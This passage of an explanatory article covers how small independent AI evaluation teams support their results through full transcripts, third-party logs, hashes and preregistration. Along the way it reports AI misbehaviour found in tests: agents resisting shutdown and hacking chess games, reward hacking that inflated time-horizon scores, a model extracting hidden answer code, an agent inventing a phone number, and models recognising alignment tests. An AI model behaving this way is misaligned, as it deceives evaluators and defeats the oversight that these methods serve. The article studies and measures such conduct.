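# How small independent teams make their AI evaluation results believable

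## Why do results from small independent teams need extra support?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. The companies that develop the models, called labs, run many of these tests and publish results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Government institutes also run evaluations, as do a few specialist organisations that get early access from the labs. Small teams of one to about a dozen people publish results too, without the backing of a lab, university or government institute. Most use the models through the same paid interface as any other customer.

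In September 2026, executives of six large technology companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Without an agreed way to tell a good test from a bad one, readers rely on the reputation of whoever ran it, and a small team has little reputation.

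### One test, from prompt to score

Suppose a team wants to know whether an AI agent, a model that can use software tools over many steps, can book a flight. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, also uses a flight-booking agent as an example in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, but most of the details here are made up.

The team writes a prompt asking the model to book a customer the cheapest direct flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 3 May, within the airline's rules. Software sends the model this prompt and a list of tools, such as one that searches flights and one that creates a reservation. The model's output includes a request to search. The software runs the search in a mock airline system, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a closing message or reaches a limit on steps or spending.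 The harness is the software around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. The transcript is the complete record of the run, including every prompt, output, tool call and tool result.

A well-built grader then scores the run by checking the airline's database for a reservation with the right name, date and fare, rather than relying on the closing message, which may read "Your flight has been booked". If the reservation is there, the run counts as a success. Because a model's outputs vary from run to run, the team repeats the task, perhaps fifty times, and reports the share of successes.

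Now suppose the share is 10%. The team reads the transcripts and finds that most runs hit the step limit while the agent was still comparing fares. It raises the limit and rewrites an ambiguous instruction, and the share climbs to 60% with the same model. Using prompts, tools, budget and repeated attempts to draw out a capability or behaviour is called elicitation. Because elicitation affects the score, a score always measures a model and a harness together.

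Even a careful test can go wrong at the grading step. Anthropic reports that on a flight-booking problem from τ²-bench, a public test set, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that led to a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked the run as a failure.

### Who the small teams are

The best-known example is probably Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that reported in 2025 that some leading AI agents resist being shut down even when told not to, and that agents sometimes cheat at chess by hacking the game environment. The Wall Street Journal and the BBC covered the results. An early job advertisement, *Palisade is hiring Research Engineers*, listed a staff of three, one of them part-time. Palisade has since added a head of policy, a partnership manager and more technical staff, so it is now near the upper limit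 of what counts as a small team. It is funded by philanthropy, and the Open Philanthropy page *Palisade Research General Support* records a recommended grant of $1.68 million.

Many independent teams are very small. In a fellowship project, one or two early-career researchers typically spend a few months on a single question under a mentor. Researchers working alone often pay for model access themselves and publish their results on a blog.

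Evaluators with lab partnerships, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio, have access that small independent teams lack, though they are not large organisations either. Under agreements described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, outside assessors can receive saved intermediate versions of a model, source code and training data, and can talk to the engineers responsible. A partnership does not guarantee good working conditions, though. NPR found that SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, while an independent evaluation often needs twenty or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators.

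Government institutes have both money and access. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. Its annual budget is dozens of times the grant to Palisade.

These differences affect whether readers believe a result, as well as the quality of the work. An institute or established evaluator that published a fabricated result would risk its access, funding and staff, and readers know this. Two researchers working together for one project have much less to lose. Their result may be excellent, but a stranger can't tell that from who they are, so the support has to come from the work itself.

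### Five reasons for doubt

A sceptical reader can doubt a striking result for five different reasons, and a practice that addresses one may do nothing about the others.

| Doubt | How it could arise in the flight test | Practice meant to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The data were invented or selected | The team typed the transcript by hand, or ran 300 trials and showed only the most dramatic one | Releasing full transcripts and code |
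| The analysis was chosen after seeing the results | The team planned to count completed bookings, found nothing interesting and switched to counting broken rules | Preregistration: a time-stamped public record of hypotheses and analysis plan, made before the data exist |
| The model was tested badly | The harness stopped every run after ten steps when the task takes fifteen | Reporting elicitation effort: the prompts, tools, budgets and attempts, including those that failed |
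| The model had seen the questions | The tasks and their answers sat on a public website that ended up in the training data | Canary strings (unique random strings in test files, which let developers filter the files out of training data or detect them there) and held-out questions (which the team never publishes) |
| The result is real but means something else | A "failed" booking was in fact a better one than the grader allowed for | Inviting the lab or other researchers to reply |

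Practices and problems don't match as neatly as a table suggests. Full transcripts also help a reader spot a harness that limits the model or a misleading score, and a lab that replies may point out that the team used the wrong settings. One practice also doesn't make up for the lack of another. For example, preregistering the analysis doesn't fix contamination, which means that the test questions are in the model's training data or that an agent can find the answers during the test.

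The worry about meaning is the hardest of the five to settle, because it can remain even when a team is completely honest and does competent work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an example from METR's testing of GPT-5.4. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task the test is meant to measure. When those runs were no longer counted as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The first estimate was more than twice what it should have been, even though every run had been recorded accurately.

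Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when high scores might lead to it being blocked from deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, against none in the comparison samples. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A team can at least make misreading less likely by stating what a test is for. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry, recommends this so that readers can judge whether the design suits the aim.

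Official guidance already asks for most of the practices in the table. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which calls preregistration best practice. The guide also tells evaluators to keep full logs, record the settings they tried and discarded, and consider keeping questions private. It is less helpful to a team of two because it explicitly leaves open which of its recommendations an evaluator with few resources should put first. It also doesn't cover tests of agents or of how a model tends to behave, although it adds that much of its advice carries over to agents. Palisade's chess and shutdown results come from these kinds of test.

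### Three kinds of claim

How much support a result needs depends on what the team claims. "This can happen", "this happens at rate X" and "the model cannot do this" need different evidence, even though they sound like weaker and stronger versions of the same statement.

To show that something can happen, a team needs only one genuine case. If an agent once hacked its environment to win at chess, then agents can do so, however many other games passed without incident. The case must be authentic and match the team's description, which means that nobody doctored the transcript and the prompt didn't tell the agent to cheat. Claims of this kind are natural for a team with little money because they don't need a large sample.

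The claim that a behaviour can happen is the one readers most easily exaggerate. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs. A team that runs the test 300 times has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the team then publishes that one transcript, it has proved that the behaviour can happen, but many readers will conclude that it is common.

A claim about a rate therefore has to include the runs in which nothing happened, and it has to be based on enough runs. With 10 successes in 20 runs, the usual 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way; with 200 in 400, it is about 5. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of single attempts. The chance that it succeeds in all three of three attempts is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A team could honestly report any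 of these three figures for the same agent on the same task, so it has to say which rate it means. If the team claims that one model does better than another, it has to score both in the same way, and OpenAI's playbook advises keeping the tasks and budget the same as well.

"The model cannot do this" is the hardest of the three claims to support, and small teams should probably make it least often. No number of failures proves it. Zero successes in 100 independent runs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and that bound holds only for the harness the team used. The task itself may also be broken. Anthropic notes that this is the usual explanation when a leading model scores 0% over many attempts. For instance, the grader may check for a file in a location that the instructions never mention.

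Budget matters just as much. OpenAI cites a hacking test by UK AISI in which raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of the range. When that happens, the playbook treats the score as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI has a commercial interest here, because such tests cover its own models and it advises evaluators to run a baseline through Codex, its own agent software, but the point about lower bounds holds regardless. A team with a small budget can report that it failed to draw out a capability, but that doesn't show the capability is absent.

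### Credibility and independence

An evaluation's independence depends on who paid for it, who chose the evaluator and who could have stopped publication. Its credibility, meaning whether a reader should believe the result, is a separate question. Public discussion tends to confuse the two, and small teams often present themselves as independent as though that made their results credible.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define an independent evaluation as one in which the evaluators use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. They distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the resources it runs on. Among the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, teams that had authority over the design but not the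 resources never got beyond partial independence. A small team that tests a lab's model through a paid account is in a similar position, because it controls the test's design but the lab can change the model or close the account. A philanthropic grant is a more secure form of support than free credits from a lab, which the lab can withdraw.

Even complete independence removes only one motive for distortion, the wish to please the lab. A team may still use a bad harness, a small sample or contaminated questions, and it may have motives of its own. Palisade Research's *Research Lead*, another job advertisement, describes an organisation "aiming to slow potentially dangerous research". A group with that purpose has some reason to prefer alarming findings, much as a lab has reason to prefer reassuring ones. This does not make its chess result false, but a reader who knows of the aim will want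 to see the evidence. Independence may even reduce the quality of an evaluation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that outside assessors without conflicts of interest often lack the access they need to assess risk, and treat independence, access and rigour as separate requirements.

A team that depends on AI companies can still be credible. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Readers can take that into account and still find METR's figures persuasive if its methods are sound.

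Much of the argument over outside evaluators in autumn 2026 was about their independence. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists funding, access and reporting lines as the unanswered questions. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* had already proposed that the labs pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator relies on a single company. Such a fund could well make evaluators more independent, but it would not show whether a particular test was any good.

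Small independent teams need to support their results with evidence that outsiders can inspect. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but gives only her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying outright, but should not have to trust their judgement calls on hard scientific questions. She concedes that METR itself was not fully open about its investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It published an account of its methods but not its prompts or code. Readers may well trust METR without these, but two unknown researchers cannot count even on the trust Cotra assumes, that the runs took place as described.

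## What can a stranger check when all transcripts and code are released?

Palisade Research tries to make that trust unnecessary by linking every number it publishes to the runs behind it. Its research lead, Dmitrii Volkov, explained the method in a short talk, *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* (2025), using the chess study as his example. In the study, AI agents played against a strong chess program and could also run commands on the computer hosting the game. Some overwrote the file storing the pieces' positions. Others tried to replace their opponent, or used their own copy of a chess engine to find moves. How often this happened varied widely between models.

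### From a game to a percentage

The study followed a standard process. Agents played the games, a language model and a human scored them, and the team drew charts for the paper. Palisade kept a record at each step.

While the games run, a copy of every call to a model goes to an outside tracing provider, a company that stores records of software activity for its customers. Volkov argues that Palisade can't edit these copies later, so it can't claim that a model wrote something the model didn't write.

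Palisade's team puts all its experimental data into a repository, a shared store that keeps earlier versions of every file. The paper includes only what is in the repository. This matters most while the scoring is still changing. A team may try several definitions of a "hack" within a few weeks, and two researchers can easily end up counting by different rules, so Palisade's researchers merge their work into one common version early and often.

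A server builds the charts and the paper automatically from the repository, so no figure can depend on a correction that exists only on one person's laptop. If a bar on a chart moves between two drafts, a colleague can compare the two versions and find the change that caused it.

Volkov's example is a chart that shows 13%. Suppose this means 26 hacked games out of 200 (the counts are made up). A reader with all the transcripts and code could find the 26 games, see whether the language model or the human marked each one as a hack, and read the transcripts. If in four of them the agent only looked at the board file and then played on normally, the reader could exclude those four and get 11%.

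Volkov says this kind of record has already settled one public argument. A widely shared Twitter thread had accused Palisade of "parroting extraordinary claims". After Palisade contacted the critic and showed them the data, the critic agreed that Palisade was right and withdrew the accusation. This is Palisade's own account, from a talk that ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. Volkov names neither the critic nor the research, so an outsider can't check what changed the critic's mind. Palisade also helped the critic go through the data, and a stranger who downloads a repository usually doesn't get that help.

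### All the transcripts or a selection

Volkov notes that language model researchers commonly publish transcripts of a few selected runs. These may be enough to support a claim that something can happen, but for a claim about how often it happens, the reader also needs the total number of runs and has to take the team's word for that number.

A stranger can check how a team chose which runs to count only if the release includes the runs it left out of its analysis. Runs crash, hit spending limits or turn out to have used the wrong settings, and the team has to decide which of them count. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision of this kind in a test of whether an agent could build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. People had to step in five times. The team counted only one of these against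 the agent, which had lost track of a password it had been given. Another was a crash in the software around the model, which the team classed as an infrastructure fault. They flagged this as a judgement call and published the full logs, so a reader who thinks a usable agent should survive such a crash can count it as a failure.

Full transcripts also let readers redo the scoring, which can change a result substantially. OpenAI reported that METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when the same runs were rescored. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and staff flag more by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and settle the final scores.

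With a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even this procedure didn't produce a usable number. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR published three estimates of the time horizon at which the model succeeds half the time, all from the same set of runs:

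| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. A small team that published only the first figure would have followed a defensible rule, but its readers would not have known that another rule gives a result more than twenty times higher. OpenAI recommends that reports show which apparent successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. With full transcripts, readers who disagree with the decision can also recalculate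 the result.

Readers may find things in the transcripts that nobody thought to score. In the App Store test, the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for help. Apple approved the app anyway, so the run succeeded by the test's main criterion. Kapoor and colleagues discovered the invented number only when they went through the logs. Earlier in the same run, the agent had asked for help when it couldn't find its login details, so a reader who saw only that exchange would have thought the agent more honest than it was.

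### What code adds

Code and transcripts allow different checks, and teams sometimes release only one of them.

With the code alone, a stranger can run the test again, perhaps on a newer model. They can check the prompts for hints that push the model towards the reported behaviour, and the grader for mistakes. But they can't tell whether the published runs took place or whether the team scored them correctly. If a rerun gives a different result, they have no original transcripts to compare it with.

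With the transcripts alone, a stranger can count the runs, rescore them and see what the model received and produced at each step. In the flight-booking test from the previous section, they could see that most runs stopped while the agent was still comparing fares. But they couldn't raise the step limit to find out what would have happened next. They may also miss a mistake in the grader if the transcript shows only the word "failed".

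With both the transcripts and the code, a stranger can run the recorded outputs through the released grader and check that the result matches the published percentage. This requires no new calls to the model, so it costs almost nothing and works even after the lab has withdrawn the model. They can also change one element, such as a sentence in the prompt, and rerun the test to see whether the behaviour depends on it. Critics of Palisade's shutdown tests focused on the wording of the instructions, and that kind of dispute is hard to settle without the code.

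Outsiders have found at least one serious error by running released code. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company much larger than a small independent team, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write low-level programs for graphics chips. Sakana claimed that these programs often ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions, and it published them. Within days, outsiders ran the code and found that one program with a very large claimed speed-up was slower than the standard version. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the test software, which in some cases let it avoid the check for correct answers. Sakana's own researchers had missed this reward hacking.

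A stranger can also use a published product to narrow a claim without refuting it. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code written in C into instructions a computer can execute. Kapoor and colleagues point to technical deficiencies documented in the project's issue tracker, a public list of known faults. They still regard the compiler as strong evidence that agents can work productively on a well-specified task for a long time. It is weaker evidence that the result is good enough for professional use, as anyone could see by inspecting the compiler.

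### Could the team have invented the transcripts?

A language model can write a convincing fake transcript in seconds, so a repository of transcripts is weak evidence that the runs happened if only the team has handled the files.

Third-party logging helps, but how much depends on how the logs are collected. In one common arrangement, the team's own software sends the third party a copy of each exchange afterward. The third party can show that nobody has altered the copy since it arrived, but a dishonest team could have sent invented text. In a stronger arrangement, the team sends its requests through an intermediary, which passes them to the lab and records the answers directly. The team would then need the intermediary's help to forge a transcript. Volkov doesn't say which arrangement Palisade used.

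Neither arrangement prevents a team from choosing which trials to release. The team could leave logging off until the final batch, or run the other trials from a second account. A reader can look for gaps in the run numbers, or ask whether the lab's bill matches the amount of text in the logs. The lab may have its own record of the calls, which would be the best confirmation available, but it has little reason to search for that record to help a team whose result embarrasses it.

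Volkov says the system gives Palisade itself some assurance that a result is real. A stranger gets the same assurance only if they can open the provider's original records, rather than files the team exported from them. A team that uses an outside provider should probably publish read-only links to those records.

Third-party logs are most valuable when the reported behaviour is rare or the test costs too much for anyone to repeat. If agents really hack 13% of their chess games, a sceptic who runs 50 games with the released code has a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one hack (1 − 0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.999), so an invented result of that size would be easy to expose. If the claimed rate is 1%, the same 50 games would contain no hacks about 60% of the time even if the claim were true.

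### Why an honest result may not repeat

A rerun can give a different result even if the original team did everything right. At the 13% rate mentioned earlier, a stranger who runs 50 games should expect six or seven hacks, but could easily see as few as two or as many as eleven by chance. Three hacks, or 6%, would not contradict the original result, although people on social media might well see it as a failed replication.

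The variation can be greater when agents work for days in the outside world. Kapoor and colleagues warn that runs of the same agent may differ more than two different agents do. Their agent waited ten days for Apple's decision, and anyone who repeats the test will also face different reviewers and possibly different rules. A later agent might find the published account of the first attempt online.

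Changes in the test software can also change results. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* update, METR (2026) changed some of its tasks and moved to Inspect, a free evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. When it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, every estimate changed somewhat. Because METR changed the tasks and the software together, readers can't tell from the before-and-after figures alone how much each contributed. A stranger who rebuilds a small team's harness from a written description will introduce many such changes without noticing.

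The most serious obstacle is that most leading models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the lab's service. A model's name may refer to a newer version a few months later, and a lab can change the filters around a model without changing its name. Teams can reduce the uncertainty by recording the exact version, settings and date of every run, but they can't stop a lab from retiring a model. OpenAI has withdrawn o1-preview, one of the models that hacked Palisade's chess games, so nobody outside the company can rerun that part of the study. The transcripts are now the main evidence for it, so their authenticity matters more than it did in 2025.

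A small team can partly protect itself by including a model with open weights, which anyone can download and keep. Palisade's chess study also found hacking by DeepSeek R1, which has open weights. That part of the result should remain testable as long as somebody has a copy of the weights and suitable hardware.

Kapoor and colleagues write that publishing the logs of a long, open-ended test lets outsiders verify the researchers' conclusions and run analyses the researchers never tried. They add that it doesn't make the run reproducible, because nobody can recreate the same conditions. The test cost about $1,000 and depended on Apple's reviewers, so checking the logs is probably as much as a stranger can do.

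### What a team has to withhold

Some transcripts should not be public. A successful hacking test may contain a working attack on software still in use, and a biology test may contain instructions that would help someone cause harm. Agents that work with real accounts leave passwords and other people's emails in their logs. Publishing the questions can also contaminate the test, because later models may be trained on them.

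The runs a team has most reason to withhold are often the ones that support its most alarming claim. If a team reports that a model produced a dangerous attack in 5 out of 200 runs and publishes only the other 195, a stranger can check the 195 failures but none of the 5 successes.

An established evaluator can face the same difficulty for commercial reasons. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But METR reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's interpretation.

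A small team could still copy how METR handled the gap. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its own findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. A team that withholds hazardous transcripts could list every run with its score, mark each cut and give the reason. It could let a trusted expert read the complete files and report whether the scores are right. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of each withheld file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anybody edits them. The hash can't show that the transcript is genuine, but it prevents the team from quietly replacing the file later.

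Sometimes delaying the release is enough. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because other people might use agents to flood the App Store with submissions. A small team that finds a security flaw can also tell the company responsible first, then release the full transcript once the company has fixed the flaw.

### Who reads the logs?

Transcripts are persuasive only if somebody reads them or could read them without enormous effort. Kapoor and colleagues note that the logs of a long agent task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and that even automated analysis may miss important behaviour. They recommend publishing the logs partly because a wider group of readers is more likely to notice what the team overlooked.

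A stranger can expose careless scoring in an afternoon by reading a small random sample of transcripts. If a team has scored 10% of its runs wrongly, someone who reads 30 transcripts chosen at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). Small samples are less useful for finding rare events. If an agent did something alarming in 5 runs out of 1,000, a random sample of 30 would miss all five about 86% of the time.

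Search tools can help readers find rare events. Docent, from the evaluator Transluce, lets users search transcripts by describing a behaviour in ordinary language, and Scout, from Meridian Labs, uses language models to scan large sets of logs. Both are more flexible than a keyword search, which finds only the phrases the reader thought of. But a language model can miss or misread cases when it searches transcripts, just as it can when it scores them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and the same precaution makes sense for automated searches. METR combines automatic flags with human review, which is a practical model, although a team of two can't have several people look at every flagged run.

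Checking is also easier when a team runs its test in a common framework such as Inspect, because a stranger who already uses it can open the logs and rerun the code without first learning a private system. Larger tests need more infrastructure, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the organization has released Hawk, its platform for running large-scale evaluations, for others to use.

Few teams publish their evaluation records, but official guidance emphasizes keeping good ones. The International Network's guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the American standards institute. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs and, if they adjust a test as they go along, document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results, so that others can judge whether the final version was a fair test. OpenAI's list of what a report should contain covers the claim, the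 tasks, the system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks on validity, all subject to security and confidentiality, but it doesn't include publishing transcripts.

Kapoor and colleagues go further and recommend publishing the logs routinely. In their survey of long, real-world agent tests, almost every published example lacked at least one of four basic practices, which include making logs public and recording when humans intervened. Many of those tests came from organisations with far more money than a small team. A small team already has the logs on its own computers, so releasing them may be one of the easiest ways to offer readers more than a better-known evaluator does. The team can save readers time by adding an index that lists each run, its score and the step that decided the score.

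## What does preregistration add to an AI evaluation?

An outsider with a complete set of transcripts can check what a team ran and how it scored each run, but not when the team decided what to count.

A team testing the flight-booking agent described earlier suspects that it behaves differently when the prompt describes the customer as a frequent flyer, but the description actually changes nothing. The team tries four wordings and compares five measures for each: completed bookings, broken rules, steps taken, fares overpaid and false claims of success. That makes 20 comparisons. By the usual convention, each has a 5% chance of a false positive, which is a difference that appears where none exists. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Even with five comparisons, it would be 23%. This team's actual chance would be somewhat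 lower than 64%, because measures taken from the same runs tend to be correlated, but still far above 5%.

Trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result is known as p-hacking. A team can do this honestly, believing that it is fixing a clumsy prompt or dropping an uninformative measure. Releasing the winning runs doesn't expose the p-hacking, because those runs are genuine. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that even a rerun may appear to confirm the result, because the researcher chose that configuration for the answer it gives on that model. If the team published all 20 comparisons, a reader could correct for them, for instance by requiring a false-positive rate of 0.25% for each, but a reader who sees only one doesn't know that a correction is needed.

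Preregistration deals with this by letting readers compare the published result with a plan that is older than the data.

### What the plan has to fix

A vague plan is nearly worthless, because almost any analysis will fit it. For the frequent-flyer test, the difference might look like this (the details are made up):

| Item | Leaves room for choice | Binds the team |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "A leading model" | The exact version, and what the team will do if the lab withdraws it |
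| Prompts and settings | "A prompt mentioning the customer's status" | The full text of both prompts, the tools, the step limit and the sampling settings |
| Sample size | "Enough runs to see a pattern" | 400 runs per prompt, with no early stopping |
| Scoring rule | "Rule violations" | The share of runs whose final reservation breaks any of twelve listed rules |
| Exclusions | "Failed runs" | Rerun once any run that crashes before the first tool call, and count all the others |
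| Result against the hypothesis | Nothing | If the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, the team reports that it found no effect |

Thomas and colleagues offer a template for this kind of plan, based on the AsPredicted registry's short form. They ask researchers to write the measured quantity as a formula over valid outputs, define a valid output, and set a limit on invalid outputs above which they will abandon the model. They consider the rule for choosing a model precise enough if a third party could apply it without asking the team, and the same test would work for the template's other rows.

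The last row is probably the easiest to leave out. The developer of PRML, a tool for time-stamping evaluation criteria, read all 29 case studies published by Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. In a funding appeal on Manifund, the developer reports that a reader can work out the decision rule in only three, and that only one gives an explicit number. The developer has an interest in finding a gap that PRML could fill, but has published the document-by-document record behind the count.

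### Proving that the plan came first

The simplest way to date a plan is to upload it to a public registry such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework (OSF). The registry records when it received the plan, and the team can't change that date later. The date shows that the plan existed in that wording by then, but the team could already have collected data.

Programmers often use a git tag instead. Git is software that stores successive versions of files, and a tag labels one version. This is convenient because the plan sits beside the code. However, the dates in git come from the team's own computer, and the owner of a repository can change them or move the tag. A tag is much better evidence if the team sends it straight to a public site where outsiders can copy it.

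A third option is to publish a hash of the plan (a SHA-256 hash, for example), as a team can also do for withheld transcripts. The team can then keep the plan secret, which is useful if it contains test questions, and release it after the test so readers can check it against the hash. The hash contains no date, so showing that the plan came before the test depends on where and when the team published the hash. PRML addresses this by having an independent authority sign the hash together with the time. Its developer claims only that this proves the team set its threshold before the test, not that the result is correct.

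A team that keeps its hashes private can also commit to many plans. In the frequent-flyer test, the team could write 20 plans, one for each comparison, and get a genuine timestamp for each hash. After running all 20 tests, it could reveal one plan that worked and delete the others. It would again have a 64% chance of finding such a plan, and the receipt would pass every check.

Thomas and colleagues argue that registries make it harder for a team to register many plans and report only the one that succeeded. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF makes registrations public after an embargo, including those for unsuccessful plans. A team determined to cheat could still spread its plans over several accounts. A team that publishes hashes instead of using a registry could get part of the same protection by publishing a numbered list of every plan it commits to, so that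 readers can ask about any it doesn't report.

### PREP-Eval, from goals to final report

Small teams that have never registered a study can follow the protocol in *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues. They consider it particularly valuable for small and medium-sized teams without an established way of running evaluations. A summary, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, sets out six phases.

In the first phase, the team decides what it wants to learn and reviews its resources and constraints. In the second, it chooses a method, justifies the choice and specifies the analysis. In the third, it writes a project plan, circulates it for comments and submits it to a time-stamped repository. In the fourth, after submitting the plan, it runs pilots and then collects the full data. It analyzes the data in the fifth phase, and in the sixth it draws its conclusions and completes the registration with a final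 report that explains every departure from the plan.

The preregistered plan can change, and Carro and colleagues describe it as "not carved in stone". That is realistic, but it leaves room for p-hacking, which tends to happen at the start of the fifth phase, when the team first looks at the data. If the team notices unexpected patterns, it may adjust the analysis before carrying it out. As a safeguard, readers can compare the original and revised plans in the final report and judge whether the reason for the change is convincing. A cautious team could take its first look at a random tenth of the runs, settle the analysis and then leave that tenth out of the final count.

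### Two studies that locked their criteria

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) is a one-person study of whether three leading models could work out unfamiliar laws of physics from everyday descriptions. In the first imaginary world, a steady push produces a steady speed instead of acceleration. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, and in the third every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second. The models had to infer the rules, restate them in a usable form, predict what would happen in new situations, and then check their own work for mistakes.

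For each world, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts into one file before collecting any data, wrote the file's hash into its header and tagged that version in git. An automatic check recomputed the hash at every change to the repository, so a silent edit would have caused an error. Any correction had to go into a new version with its own tag. The models passed 6 of 15 trials in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in the third. Zhang acknowledges that five trials per model in each world are too few to rank the models.

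The locked file is most informative where Zhang guessed wrong. In it, Zhang predicted that the most common mistake in the third world would be inventing a hidden quantity, such as energy, to explain the shrinking. Only one of the eight failures at the first stage came from this mistake. Models more often failed to see that a single rate applied to everything. Without a locked prediction, an author could easily have presented the more common mistake as the one the test was designed to catch.

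Zhang still had some choice after locking the plan. The results for the first two worlds come from a second locked round. After the first round, Zhang added a paragraph to the prompt asking for the smallest possible set of rules, and more trials passed. Zhang discloses this and keeps both plans available, but wrote the second plan knowing the first round's results. The two figures of 6 out of 15 therefore describe performance with an improved prompt.

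Zhang calls preregistration "a floor and not a ceiling", because fixed criteria don't guarantee that anyone applies them correctly. Two language models scored the answers, and the plan required a human check if the models disagreed in more than 25% of cases. That happened in all three worlds. In the first fully checked round for each world, the human agreed with OpenAI's model in 14 of 17 disputed cases for Aristotle's mechanics, but in only 2 of 12 for the steady-push world.

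In the other study, the plan stopped the research altogether. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026; Jie Zhang, not the Dong Zhang who wrote the physics study) wanted to know whether a language model could read part of a worked solution and judge if the final answer would be right. They first tested whether the model's judgements were consistent, using pass marks they had fixed in advance.

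In one of Zhu and Zhang's tests, the model ranked four solutions to the same problem and then ranked them again. The plan required a median correlation of at least 0.90 between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order, but the result was 0.40. In another test, they sent 100 ranking requests, waited a day and sent the same requests again. The plan required 99% of the rankings to match in full, but only 78% did. Because the plan ruled out lowering the thresholds or switching to another measure, they never reached their original question.

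In the same 100 repeats, the model picked the same top candidate 95% of the time, and 98.6% of its pairwise comparisons agreed. A team that chose its measure after seeing these figures could have switched to either one and called the model almost perfectly stable.

However, the pass marks were poorly chosen. In about 84% of the problems in the first test, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so the model had little to rank. Zhu and Zhang conclude that they had set thresholds for quantities nobody had measured. They now recommend running a small pilot to measure the noise, then simulating how often a good and a bad instrument would pass, before fixing a threshold. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's calls would have exposed both unreachable pass marks. PREP-Eval places pilots after registration, but Zhu and Zhang's experience is a good reason to run at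 least a small one before it.

### When a full trial run takes an afternoon

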